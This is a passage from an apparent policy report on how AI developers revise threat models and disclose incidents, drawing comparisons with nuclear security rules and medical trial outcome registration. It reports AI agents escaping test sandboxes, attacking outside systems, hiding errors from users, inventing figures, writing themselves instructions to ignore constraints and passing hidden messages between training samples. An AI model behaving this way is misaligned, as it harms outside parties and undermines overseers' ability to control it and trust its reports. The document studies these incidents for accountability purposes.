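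By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. It said that monitoring covered "most" deployment settings overall, so some remain unmonitored. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI had also learned from the events of July that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. The old ranking of risks had relied on the assumption that they could.

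### Astra and the definition of Critical

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal.

| Preparedness Framework | *Path to Astra* |
|---|---|
| "tool-augmented model" | Phrase missing from the restated definition, but the summary says "with the right tools and access" |
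| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, plus benchmark results |
| "without human intervention" | Repeated in the definition; "without a person guiding each step" in the summary |
| "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Not mentioned |

The missing phrase about tools makes little difference, since OpenAI mentions tools elsewhere in the announcement. The paraphrase of "without human intervention" is looser than the original, because a model that needs help at one or two steps would fit the paraphrase, which only rules out needing a person to guide each step.

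OpenAI's evidence came from benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws during this test. In the expert-led assessments, it took over a browser and the machine running it, and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

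These results are impressive, but the definition requires "many" critical systems and OpenAI described only a few. It also did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met, or how much the experts had helped. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. It may also have read the definition cautiously, which is the safer mistake when a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. The threshold is still vague for the next model, because OpenAI has not explained how many systems count as "many".

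On 5 November OpenAI gave a Critical rating to a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, which is designed to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI said that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown, and that the model had also found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. These counts are very large, but they cover only two pieces of software.

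#### The rule to halt development

OpenAI slowed down in the weeks before the designation. On 7 August it paused work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the stricter controls.

OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, which requires it to specify safeguards but not to finish them. It had described stricter isolation, network controls and monitoring by 18 August, and it formally concluded that Astra was Critical two weeks later. On this reading, OpenAI had already met the condition for lifting a halt when the duty to halt began.

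The framework's appendix describes safeguards and security practices for High models, and OpenAI has not identified any document as its Critical standard. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when the company considered the standard specified, or whether it thought the rule applied between 7 August, when it could not rule out the Critical level, and 1 September. *Path to Astra* could have explained this in one sentence.

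#### Why OpenAI considered release acceptable

For the release, OpenAI considered the risk that attackers would use Astra to cause severe cyber harm and the risk that Astra would cause it by taking unauthorised actions by itself. The 2025 framework already required protection against both at the Critical level, but after July OpenAI stated plainly that the second risk applies to internal development in its own research environment as well as to release.

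OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, so blocking those depends on separate filters, account monitoring and limits on access. OpenAI initially offered the most advanced cyber functions only to a group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

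OpenAI built a test for unauthorised actions based on the July attack. The test gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the runs that simulated the original conditions, and Astra in none. The result shows that OpenAI had reduced a behaviour it knew about, at least under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about attack routes that nobody has seen, which is why the company also added monitoring to the version of Astra that customers use.

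### The promised revision of the framework

In its 18 August statement, OpenAI wrote that it needed "a broader approach" than the current Preparedness Framework. It promised, without giving a date, to revise the framework so that monitoring, alignment and security would work together across training and deployment, and the text would better reflect the environments in which models operate.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical two weeks after the promise, without first publishing the update as it had once expected to. It gave GPT-6 Cyber the same designation in November. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include new system cards, a revised guide to model behaviour and an account of misalignment monitoring, but no new Preparedness Framework. Both designations therefore appear to rest on the 2025 text, though the list of posts is too short to rule out a revision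 by December.

OpenAI now applies monitoring to evaluations that its 2025 framework doesn't require. This is better than falling short of the framework, but the company could scale the monitoring back without amending the framework or adding a changelog entry.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL run continues. Developers have usually presented their safety arguments at release. Under this proposal, they would have to present one during training, when the model's abilities may still be changing and testing is unfinished.

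OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that a safety case for an AI model could soon be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

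By November OpenAI had made part of this compulsory internally. It introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. The requirement covers evaluations as well as training, so it applies to the setting in which the July attack took place.

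How much the rule protects anyone depends on the safety cases themselves. If it had applied in July, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down why the isolation would hold against the models under test, which might have exposed a weak assumption. But a company that underestimates a model can also approve a safety case with the same error. And if "safety case" now means whatever document OpenAI approves for a job, the term has become weaker since September, when the company used it for a standard it had not yet reached.

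### Which incidents OpenAI discloses

A threat model affects which events a company reports as well as which it prevents. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that people at the company knew and chose not to disclose it. According to a later Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the activity because it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI then promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

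OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September, along with six reports. It had known about the wiki for months, but changed its definition of a reportable event only after press reports about the case put pressure on it.

#### Who decides, and on what criteria

Any employee can flag a possible incident. The Indian Express reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate it further. The safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. They can publish before they have fully explained what happened, which should make disclosure faster.

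OpenAI's criteria, which IT-Online quotes, concern how much others can learn. The company aims to disclose examples that give useful evidence about how misalignment arises, what it looks like and where safeguards succeed or fail. It gives priority to:

- new mechanisms;
- meaningful changes in known behaviour;
- findings that challenge assumptions about safety or about how to reduce a risk.

These criteria are sensible for a research publication but less suitable for telling people that an AI agent has interfered with their systems. The owner of a hijacked website has an interest in knowing even if the method is familiar. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki partly because it had reported similar behaviour before, and under the new criteria that would still be a reason to give a case low priority.

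OpenAI has a separate category for complex investigations involving third parties, and said the Hugging Face attack would have belonged there. The company would decide whether a dormant wiki also belongs there. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until those criteria exist, its staff decide what counts as new, what counts as meaningful and whether to publish.

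#### What the six reports cover

| Report | What the model or agents did |
|---|---|
| Self-written instructions | Added instructions to ignore normal constraints to 27 summaries of an unreleased model's own work |
| Concealed mistakes | Told themselves, while GPT-5.6 Sol was in training, to hide errors from the user |
| Exposed access key | Used a key found online without permission, then invented the figures the user wanted |
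| Uploaded source | Put a file on the internet in order to cite it |
| Internal repository | Exchanged messages between separate training samples |
| Shared files | Used public websites to share files, although the task called for local files only |

Several of these events would be hard to call security breaches, so the disclosure framework widens what OpenAI reports. The Indian Express says the model in the first report was an unreleased version of Astra and that OpenAI saw no such behaviour in the version it released. A claim about the released model can therefore be true while an earlier version behaves differently inside the company, as the July attack also showed.

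OpenAI warned that the six cases are not a full account of known misalignment, do not show how often it happens and do not represent the full range of severity. Readers can learn from them what kinds of behaviour to look for, but a rise or fall in the number of reports would not show whether OpenAI's models are becoming safer, because the company could change how many cases it selects.

#### Outside assessors

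If a company's own staff select the incidents, outsiders with access could check the selection. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some internal models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

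Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

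These limits matter for an event like the one on the German wiki, which people inside OpenAI knew about. An assessor may never find such an event by examining training data, but might hear of it by talking freely with staff. METR's two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focus on OpenAI's largest RL run, which was already among the activities OpenAI watched most closely before July. But the attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation.

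### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Agents from developers other than OpenAI also caused harm during tests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party.

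Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to faulty test software and operational mistakes. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, its test machines were connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. In OpenAI's account, by contrast, the models got past controls meant to contain them. If a model attacks a real company because its testers told it the target was simulated, disconnecting the machines from the internet may be enough. OpenAI had a stronger reason to revise its threat model, because its models had created the connection themselves.

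Anthropic's explanation still leaves open what its safety claims should cover. The harm to outsiders was the same whether a model or a badly connected machine caused it. A claim that covers only deliberate wrongdoing by a model excludes accidents in which the model does exactly what its testers asked.

Anthropic, Google and Meta were each slow to detect, confirm or report incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. Any list of incidents it published before late September was therefore incomplete, even if it included everything Anthropic knew. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. The Indian Express lists Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI was also slow, notifying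 Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government website.

These late disclosures added incidents to the public record, but they do not show that Anthropic, Google or Meta extended any safety claim to cover testing. That would require a change to a framework, a system card or a Risk Report. Readers also cannot tell from the delays what prompted each disclosure. A company that finds an old incident by searching its own logs has improved its monitoring, while one that confirms an incident after a victim complains may not have.

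The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. The TechRadar article's author puts the true total across the four companies at more than 80. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 at OpenAI alone and alleged that they showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The two figures cover different companies, so their similarity is a coincidence, and neither the allegation nor the author's private tally is an agreed count.

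In mid-October three US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published guidance on responding to such incidents. According to the TechRadar article, their definition of a control incident excludes actions that result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The agencies treat those actions as instructed. This helps investigators find the cause of an incident, because it separates a model that misbehaves on its own from one that an attacker has hijacked. But a developer that used the definition for its public reports could leave out a case in which an agent broke into another company's systems because of instructions hidden in a web page.

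## Which records would have shown each revision

In nuclear regulation and medical research, someone defines in advance what a power plant must withstand or what a drug must achieve, and may later change the definition to one that is easier to meet. Nuclear regulators and medical journals have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers have. Both fields keep records of such changes, and the gaps in those records suggest what an AI developer should publish when it revises a threat model.

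### The attack a nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides what kind of attack the country's nuclear power plants must be able to stop. Its "design basis threat" specifies the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, and the largest vehicle bomb they might use. This is a threat model, but the regulator writes one for all plants, while each AI developer writes its own. It covers less than the worst possible attack, leaving out attacks from the air, for example. A 1967 rule, written with a Cuban attack on Florida in mind, also excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States".

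The commission tests plants with mock attacks, in which the attackers normally use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. Passing such a test is little evidence of how well a plant could defend against a larger attack.

The first version dates from the late 1970s. The commission added vehicle bombs after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant. In April 2003, in response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, it increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and raised the maximum size of the vehicle bomb.

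The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 2003 revision. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) calls the process generally logical and well defined. But it reports that the commission dropped parts of a January 2003 draft after the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, objected to them.

| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | What happened |
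|---|---|---|
| A larger vehicle bomb | Such bombs are unlikely, and some sites lack the land for barriers | Staff reduced it to the size the industry proposed |
| A longer list of weapons | Too expensive to defend against, or typical of a foreign enemy | Staff removed several, and the commissioners removed two more |
| An employee who joins the attack violently | No cost-effective defence | The commissioners kept the threat, but let plants reduce its likelihood by vetting and monitoring staff |

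Commission officials told GAO that the staff had changed their recommendations because of further analysis of intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of the objections. GAO did not claim otherwise, but it criticised the commission for having the same staff assess the threat and hear the industry's complaints at the same time, which made it look as though the industry had shaped the assessment. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and called the influence "inappropriate" in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*. GAO's wording fits the evidence better, because an objection can be self-interested and still be correct. The staff also concluded, for instance, that attackers had rarely used vehicle bombs as large as the one in the draft.

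The commissioners' decision to remove two weapons is harder to explain. The staff had reported that one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and that the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The summary of the commissioners' changes included no reason for removing them. The commissioners' written votes include some reasons, but these differ. One commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that attackers had become more likely to use them, but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. The commission had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable, and its officials told GAO that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

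GAO could reconstruct all this because the commission had kept the draft, the industry's comments and the votes. Comparing the old and new threats would have shown only that the threat had grown. A useful record therefore has to include the proposals the decision-makers rejected as well as the words they changed.

GAO recommended that the commission keep its threat analysts apart from the industry and write explicit criteria. GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. The commission had assigned other staff to hear from the industry after the analysts made their first assessment. For the criteria, GAO's follow-up cites a 2007 rule that added new threats and clarified what "enemy of the United States" meant. The follow-up mentions no criteria for other threats that private guards could not reasonably handle, although GAO had asked for them. An agency can apparently have a recommendation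 marked as implemented without fully addressing it.

#### Keeping the details secret

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) gives a general description of the attack that guards must be able to defeat. The commission kept details such as specific weapons and ammunition in restricted documents, because a full list of weapons would help an attacker choose one that isn't on it. AI developers can object to publishing their threat models for the same reason.

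The commission also invited comments on the general description, received 919, and published its position on each topic. Several commenters wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number on 11 September. The commission disagreed, pointed out that official reports differed on whether that day's hijackings were one attack or four, and recorded that no action was required. Even readers who disagree can see that the commission considered the question.

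The commission can revise its restricted documents without changing the public rule, provided that they stay within the rule's general wording, so it could drop a weapon from them without the public finding out. Anthropic's unpublished list of worrying biological abilities has the same weakness. A developer could reduce this weakness by publishing a notice whenever such a document changes, with the date, the direction of the change and a statement from an outside body that has read both versions. If the direction would reveal an undefended route, the developer could leave it out until it had dealt with the danger.

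#### The 2026 changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is now loosening its security rules. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes a long list of changes under a presidential order to reduce "unnecessary burdens". It estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how heavily future dollars are discounted. The commission allowed a month for comments and prepared an unofficial redline to help readers find the changes.

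Critics could therefore respond before the changes took effect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that owners could rely on local police instead of their own armed guards. The group praised one proposal, which would strengthen protection of a fuel that terrorists might use in a nuclear weapon. It also reported that the commission had eliminated its security office, which had housed both the threat analysts and the staff who were supposed to hear from the industry instead of the analysts. The reorganisation may have ended the separation that GAO asked for.

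Another change affects the tests but not the definition of the threat. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that the commissioners decided in April 2026 to stop leading mock attacks by 2028. Plants will run the exercises, and the commission will observe. A plant's claim to withstand the threat will then rest on less independent evidence, but a redline of the design basis threat would not show this. OpenAI made a comparable change in 2025 when it stopped promising to test fine-tuned versions of all its models. A change record should therefore cover changes to tests as well as to definitions.

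### Outcomes registered before a medical trial

Researchers who test a treatment are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, before the trial begins. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and publish only the favorable ones. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result on each of twelve independent outcomes, it has a 46% chance of producing at least one such result (1 − 0.95¹²).

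CONSORT, a widely endorsed set of reporting guidelines, lets researchers change their outcomes during a trial if they declare and explain the change when they publish. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether researchers did so. The team compared the reported outcomes with those specified beforehand in all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took the prespecified outcomes from the trial's protocol if a version from before the trial was public, and otherwise from its registry entry. They counted declared changes as correct and sent the journal a letter of correction whenever they found an undeclared one.

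| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The trial researchers reported only 55% of the secondary outcomes correctly. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial, and declared only about one addition in seven. The percentages for the *BMJ* and *Annals* are based on very few trials, and less prominent journals may do better or worse. Still, the individual findings seem reliable, because the team published its data and feedback from the trial researchers uncovered only two errors among 756 discrepancies.

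#### How the journals responded

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it lacked the space to report every outcome and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. Goldacre and colleagues had needed between one and seven hours per trial to make that comparison, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial. AI developers also leave the comparison to readers when they publish a new framework without marking what changed. The developer already knows what it changed, so it can record the changes with far less work than each reader would need to reconstruct them.

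*The Lancet* published most of the letters, after an average of 150 days, but its editors took no position on whether the criticisms were right. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial and left another with similar errors uncorrected. *Annals* put all five letters online, then warned readers against relying on the team's assessments. After that warning, none of the trials' authors answered the criticism.

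The editors of *Annals* also objected in principle, writing that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship" because researchers sometimes choose the wrong ones. That is a good reason to let definitions change, and an AI developer that could never correct a bad threshold would be less safe. But CONSORT already permits changes, and Goldacre and colleagues had objected only to undeclared ones. They added two outcomes to their own study at the end and labelled them as late additions.

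All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT. But the *New England Journal of Medicine* told the team that it had never required authors to comply, and *JAMA* said it carefully checked for discrepancies, though its published trials still contained them. An unenforced rule can mislead readers more than no rule, because they assume that someone has checked.

### What carries over to AI

Unlike a trial's outcomes, which no longer need to change once the trial ends, an AI developer's threat model needs continual revision because attackers learn, rivals release models and each new model can do more. A developer that never revised its definitions would still be preparing for attackers as they were in 2023. Revision should therefore be routine, and COMPare's treatment of declared changes suits AI better than a ban on changes.

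CONSORT requires researchers to declare a change in the same paper as the result. The AI equivalent of that paper is the system card, which contains the safety claim. In May 2026, Anthropic printed the old and new weapons thresholds together in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. If a developer announces a change only in its framework, readers of the system card have to look it up there.

Registering a definition in advance also gives less protection in AI than in a trial, where researchers can choose which outcomes to measure before they have any data. An AI developer tests a series of similar models, so it always has some idea how the next one will score. Even a threshold published months before a release may have been written to fit known results, which is another reason to report the result under both wordings.

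Public registries keep dated copies of trial entries, including superseded ones, outside the researchers' control, whereas most AI frameworks are on the developer's own website. Even an independent registry works only if everyone agrees which document counts. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. OpenAI's two frameworks could cause similar confusion, so a change record should identify which document each safety claim depends on.

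### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Some researchers want developers to keep a safety case up to date after release. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from self-driving cars. The developer writes the argument in a form that software can partly check, and attaches measurable indicators to its claims. If an indicator passes its set limit, the claim that depends on it no longer has support, and the developer has to revise the case or change the system. In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, described at the start of this report, the developer similarly recalculates the risk during deployment when testers find a quicker way past the safeguards.

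Such a safety case records each claim, the evidence for it, the limit, and the date new evidence crossed the limit. Suppose the developer in the invented example exactly meets its limit of 0.05 added attacks, assuming that skilled teams make two attempts. If intelligence reports later suggest four attempts, the total doubles to 0.10 and the claim fails, even though neither the model nor the wording of the threat model has changed. An annual review might miss this for months.

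Automatic updates can also make a model look safer than it is if the software adds rival models to the baseline as they appear. The case should therefore keep the original baseline alongside the new one.

An indicator also can't detect a change in the claim itself. If the developer rewrites "skilled teams" as "novices", the software will check the new claim and may report no problem. A safety case that updates itself needs a separate record of edits to its claims.

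### What a change record should contain

The nuclear and medical cases, together with the revisions described in earlier sections, suggest seven fields. This list is the report's own analysis.

| Field | What the developer enters | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new text | Both wordings in full, or a notice that a restricted document changed | Readers shouldn't have to find and compare old files |
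| Direction | Which parts of the threat model or its tests became wider or narrower | One revision can do both |
| Trigger | The test result, incident, criticism, law or cost behind the change, and any proposal rejected | The commissioners' summary gave no reason for removing two weapons |
| Timing | Days until the next model release | A change just before a release deserves a closer look |
| Approver | Who decided, and whom they consulted | Someone has to answer for the decision |
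| Claims affected | Each current or coming safety claim that relies on the text | A reader of a system card may never open the framework |
| Result under the old wording | The verdict the latest model would have received | It shows whether the change altered the outcome |

Outsiders can check the text and date of a revision, but they have to rely more on the developer for its direction and trigger. Those are the easiest parts for the developer to describe in its own favor, since it can call any change a clarification. The result under the old wording is harder to misrepresent because it is a specific verdict that later evidence can contradict.

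It may also take the most work to produce. Automated tests can often support a verdict under either wording, but Anthropic's weapons findings depend heavily on human experts. MCNAIR estimates that these evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts, and says that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Most of the work is in finding such people and giving them time with the model, so asking them a second question about the old threshold would add little. But with so few experts, a single opinion might decide the result, so a developer should report how far they disagreed under each wording.

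Some old definitions will be too flawed to apply. A developer that finds its old test measured the wrong thing should be able to write "not assessed" and explain why. Readers can still learn from that answer that they can't compare the new claim with earlier ones.

The developer also needs a rule for how many earlier wordings to judge each model under. After five revisions, judging a model under every wording, past and current, would require six verdicts. Comparing only with the previous wording takes less work but can hide a gradual change. Suppose a developer first sets its threshold at an 8% success rate for skilled teams. It raises the threshold to 10% when its model is at 7%, then to 12% when the next model is at 9%. Each model passes under both the current and the previous wording, so neither record shows a crossing, yet the second model would have crossed the original threshold. A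 further comparison with the wording in force a year earlier would catch this kind of drift within the year, but it would require one more verdict per model.

### A record for Anthropic's May 2026 weapons threshold

The following record is this report's own analysis of Anthropic's change to CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It is based on documents Anthropic published.

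| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old text | The model could "significantly help" attackers, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", obtain and use weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" COVID-19 |
| New text | The model could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team lacks, for weapons "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19, compared for example with a world that has only the AI models of 2023 |
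| Direction | Mixed. The level of help is harder to reach, while the scale of harm is easier to reach and the baseline no longer moves. In most realistic cases a model would cross the old threshold first, so "not crossed" now rules out less |
| Trigger | "to better track the threat model of concern". The changelog entry on the threshold cites no test result, incident or criticism |
| Timing | In effect from 26 May 2026, two days before the release of Claude Opus 4.8 and 14 days before the system card for Claude Mythos 5 |
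| Approver | Under the policy, the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Claims affected | The findings that Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 |
| Result under the old wording | Mythos Preview, judged before the change: not crossed. Mythos 5: no published verdict, although Anthropic thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" |

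Anthropic had already published most of this in its policy, its redline and two system cards, so the record would have required little new writing. Readers would have gained the most from the trigger and the verdict on Mythos 5. The verdict would have shown whether the company's safety claim depended on the new wording.

Outside trackers can't easily fill these gaps. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* repeats Anthropic's own word for the change, "clarification," in its title. It describes the attackers and the kind of help they receive but omits the scale of harm and the baseline, the two parts that became stricter. A reader would learn that the threshold had changed, but not that it had become stricter in some ways and looser in others.

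### Seven revisions and six kinds of record

The next table, also the report's own analysis, compares what the public would have learned about seven revisions from six sources. The "company's summary" column covers what the company actually published with the revised text. The other columns are hypothetical and assume that the company had published a redline of its framework, that each law or standard had applied at the time, and that the law covered the revised policy.

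The entries mean:

- "No": readers need not have learned of the change.
- "Text": they would have seen the changed words.
- "Reason": they would have learned of the change and been given a reason.
- "Compare": they could have found it by comparing two system cards.
- "Maybe": it would have depended on the company's own judgement.
- "Effect": they would have seen the text, the reason and the latest model's result under the old wording.

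| Revision | Company's summary | Redline | SB 53 | EU Code | STREAM | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops cyberattacks as a trigger (October 2024) | No | Text | Reason | Maybe | No | Effect |
| OpenAI makes fine-tuned testing conditional (April 2025) | No | Text | Maybe | Maybe | Compare | Effect |
| OpenAI removes persuasion (April 2025) | Reason | Text | No | Maybe | No | Effect |
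| Anthropic excludes all sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | Reason | Text | Maybe | Maybe | No | Effect |
| xAI drops its capability thresholds (August 2025) | No | Text | Reason | Maybe | No | Effect |
| Anthropic redefines CB-2 (May 2026) | Reason | Text | Reason | Maybe | Compare | Effect |
| OpenAI extends monitoring to evaluations (August 2026) | No | No | No | No | No | Effect, if changes in practice count |

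A redline would have shown six of the seven revisions, more than any other existing kind of record. It is also the easiest to produce, since ordinary software can generate one from the old and new files. It helps much less with a complete rewrite, such as Anthropic's in 2024.

The "Reason" entries for SB 53 assume more disclosure than the law requires. A company that rewrote its whole framework could have published a general justification without mentioning cyberattacks. The law also allows 30 days to publish the justification. For the CB-2 change, that period would have ended on 25 June, after Anthropic published the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called its exclusion of insiders a "minor revision", so it might have decided that the change wasn't material and needed no justification. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out persuasion, so OpenAI would not have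 had to publish anything about its persuasion change.

Under the EU Code, the AI Office would have received a changelog with reasons for each of the first six revisions, but the Code would not have guaranteed the public access to any of these changelogs. The Code would also have prevented some of these changes, at least in the framework that a signatory gives the Office. It requires measurable tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation, so a signatory could not have dropped all its thresholds for either, though it could still have dropped them from a separate voluntary policy.

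STREAM would have shown the fewest of these revisions because it is a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, and most of the revisions concern other matters. It would have helped reveal the CB-2 revision, but only to readers who compared successive cards.

Of the seven revisions, only OpenAI's change to its monitoring clearly strengthened protection, and the public learned of it from the company's posts. None of the existing kinds of record would have captured it, because the Preparedness Framework stayed the same. To cover such cases, a developer would have to file a record whenever it changes a practice that a safety claim relies on, even if the framework's text does not change.

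A developer could complete every field and still mislead, for example by writing "improved clarity" as the trigger for each change. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor, who could check each stated trigger against internal drafts and minutes. GAO made a similar comparison between the commissioners' summary and their written votes, and found that the summary had left out some of their reasons.
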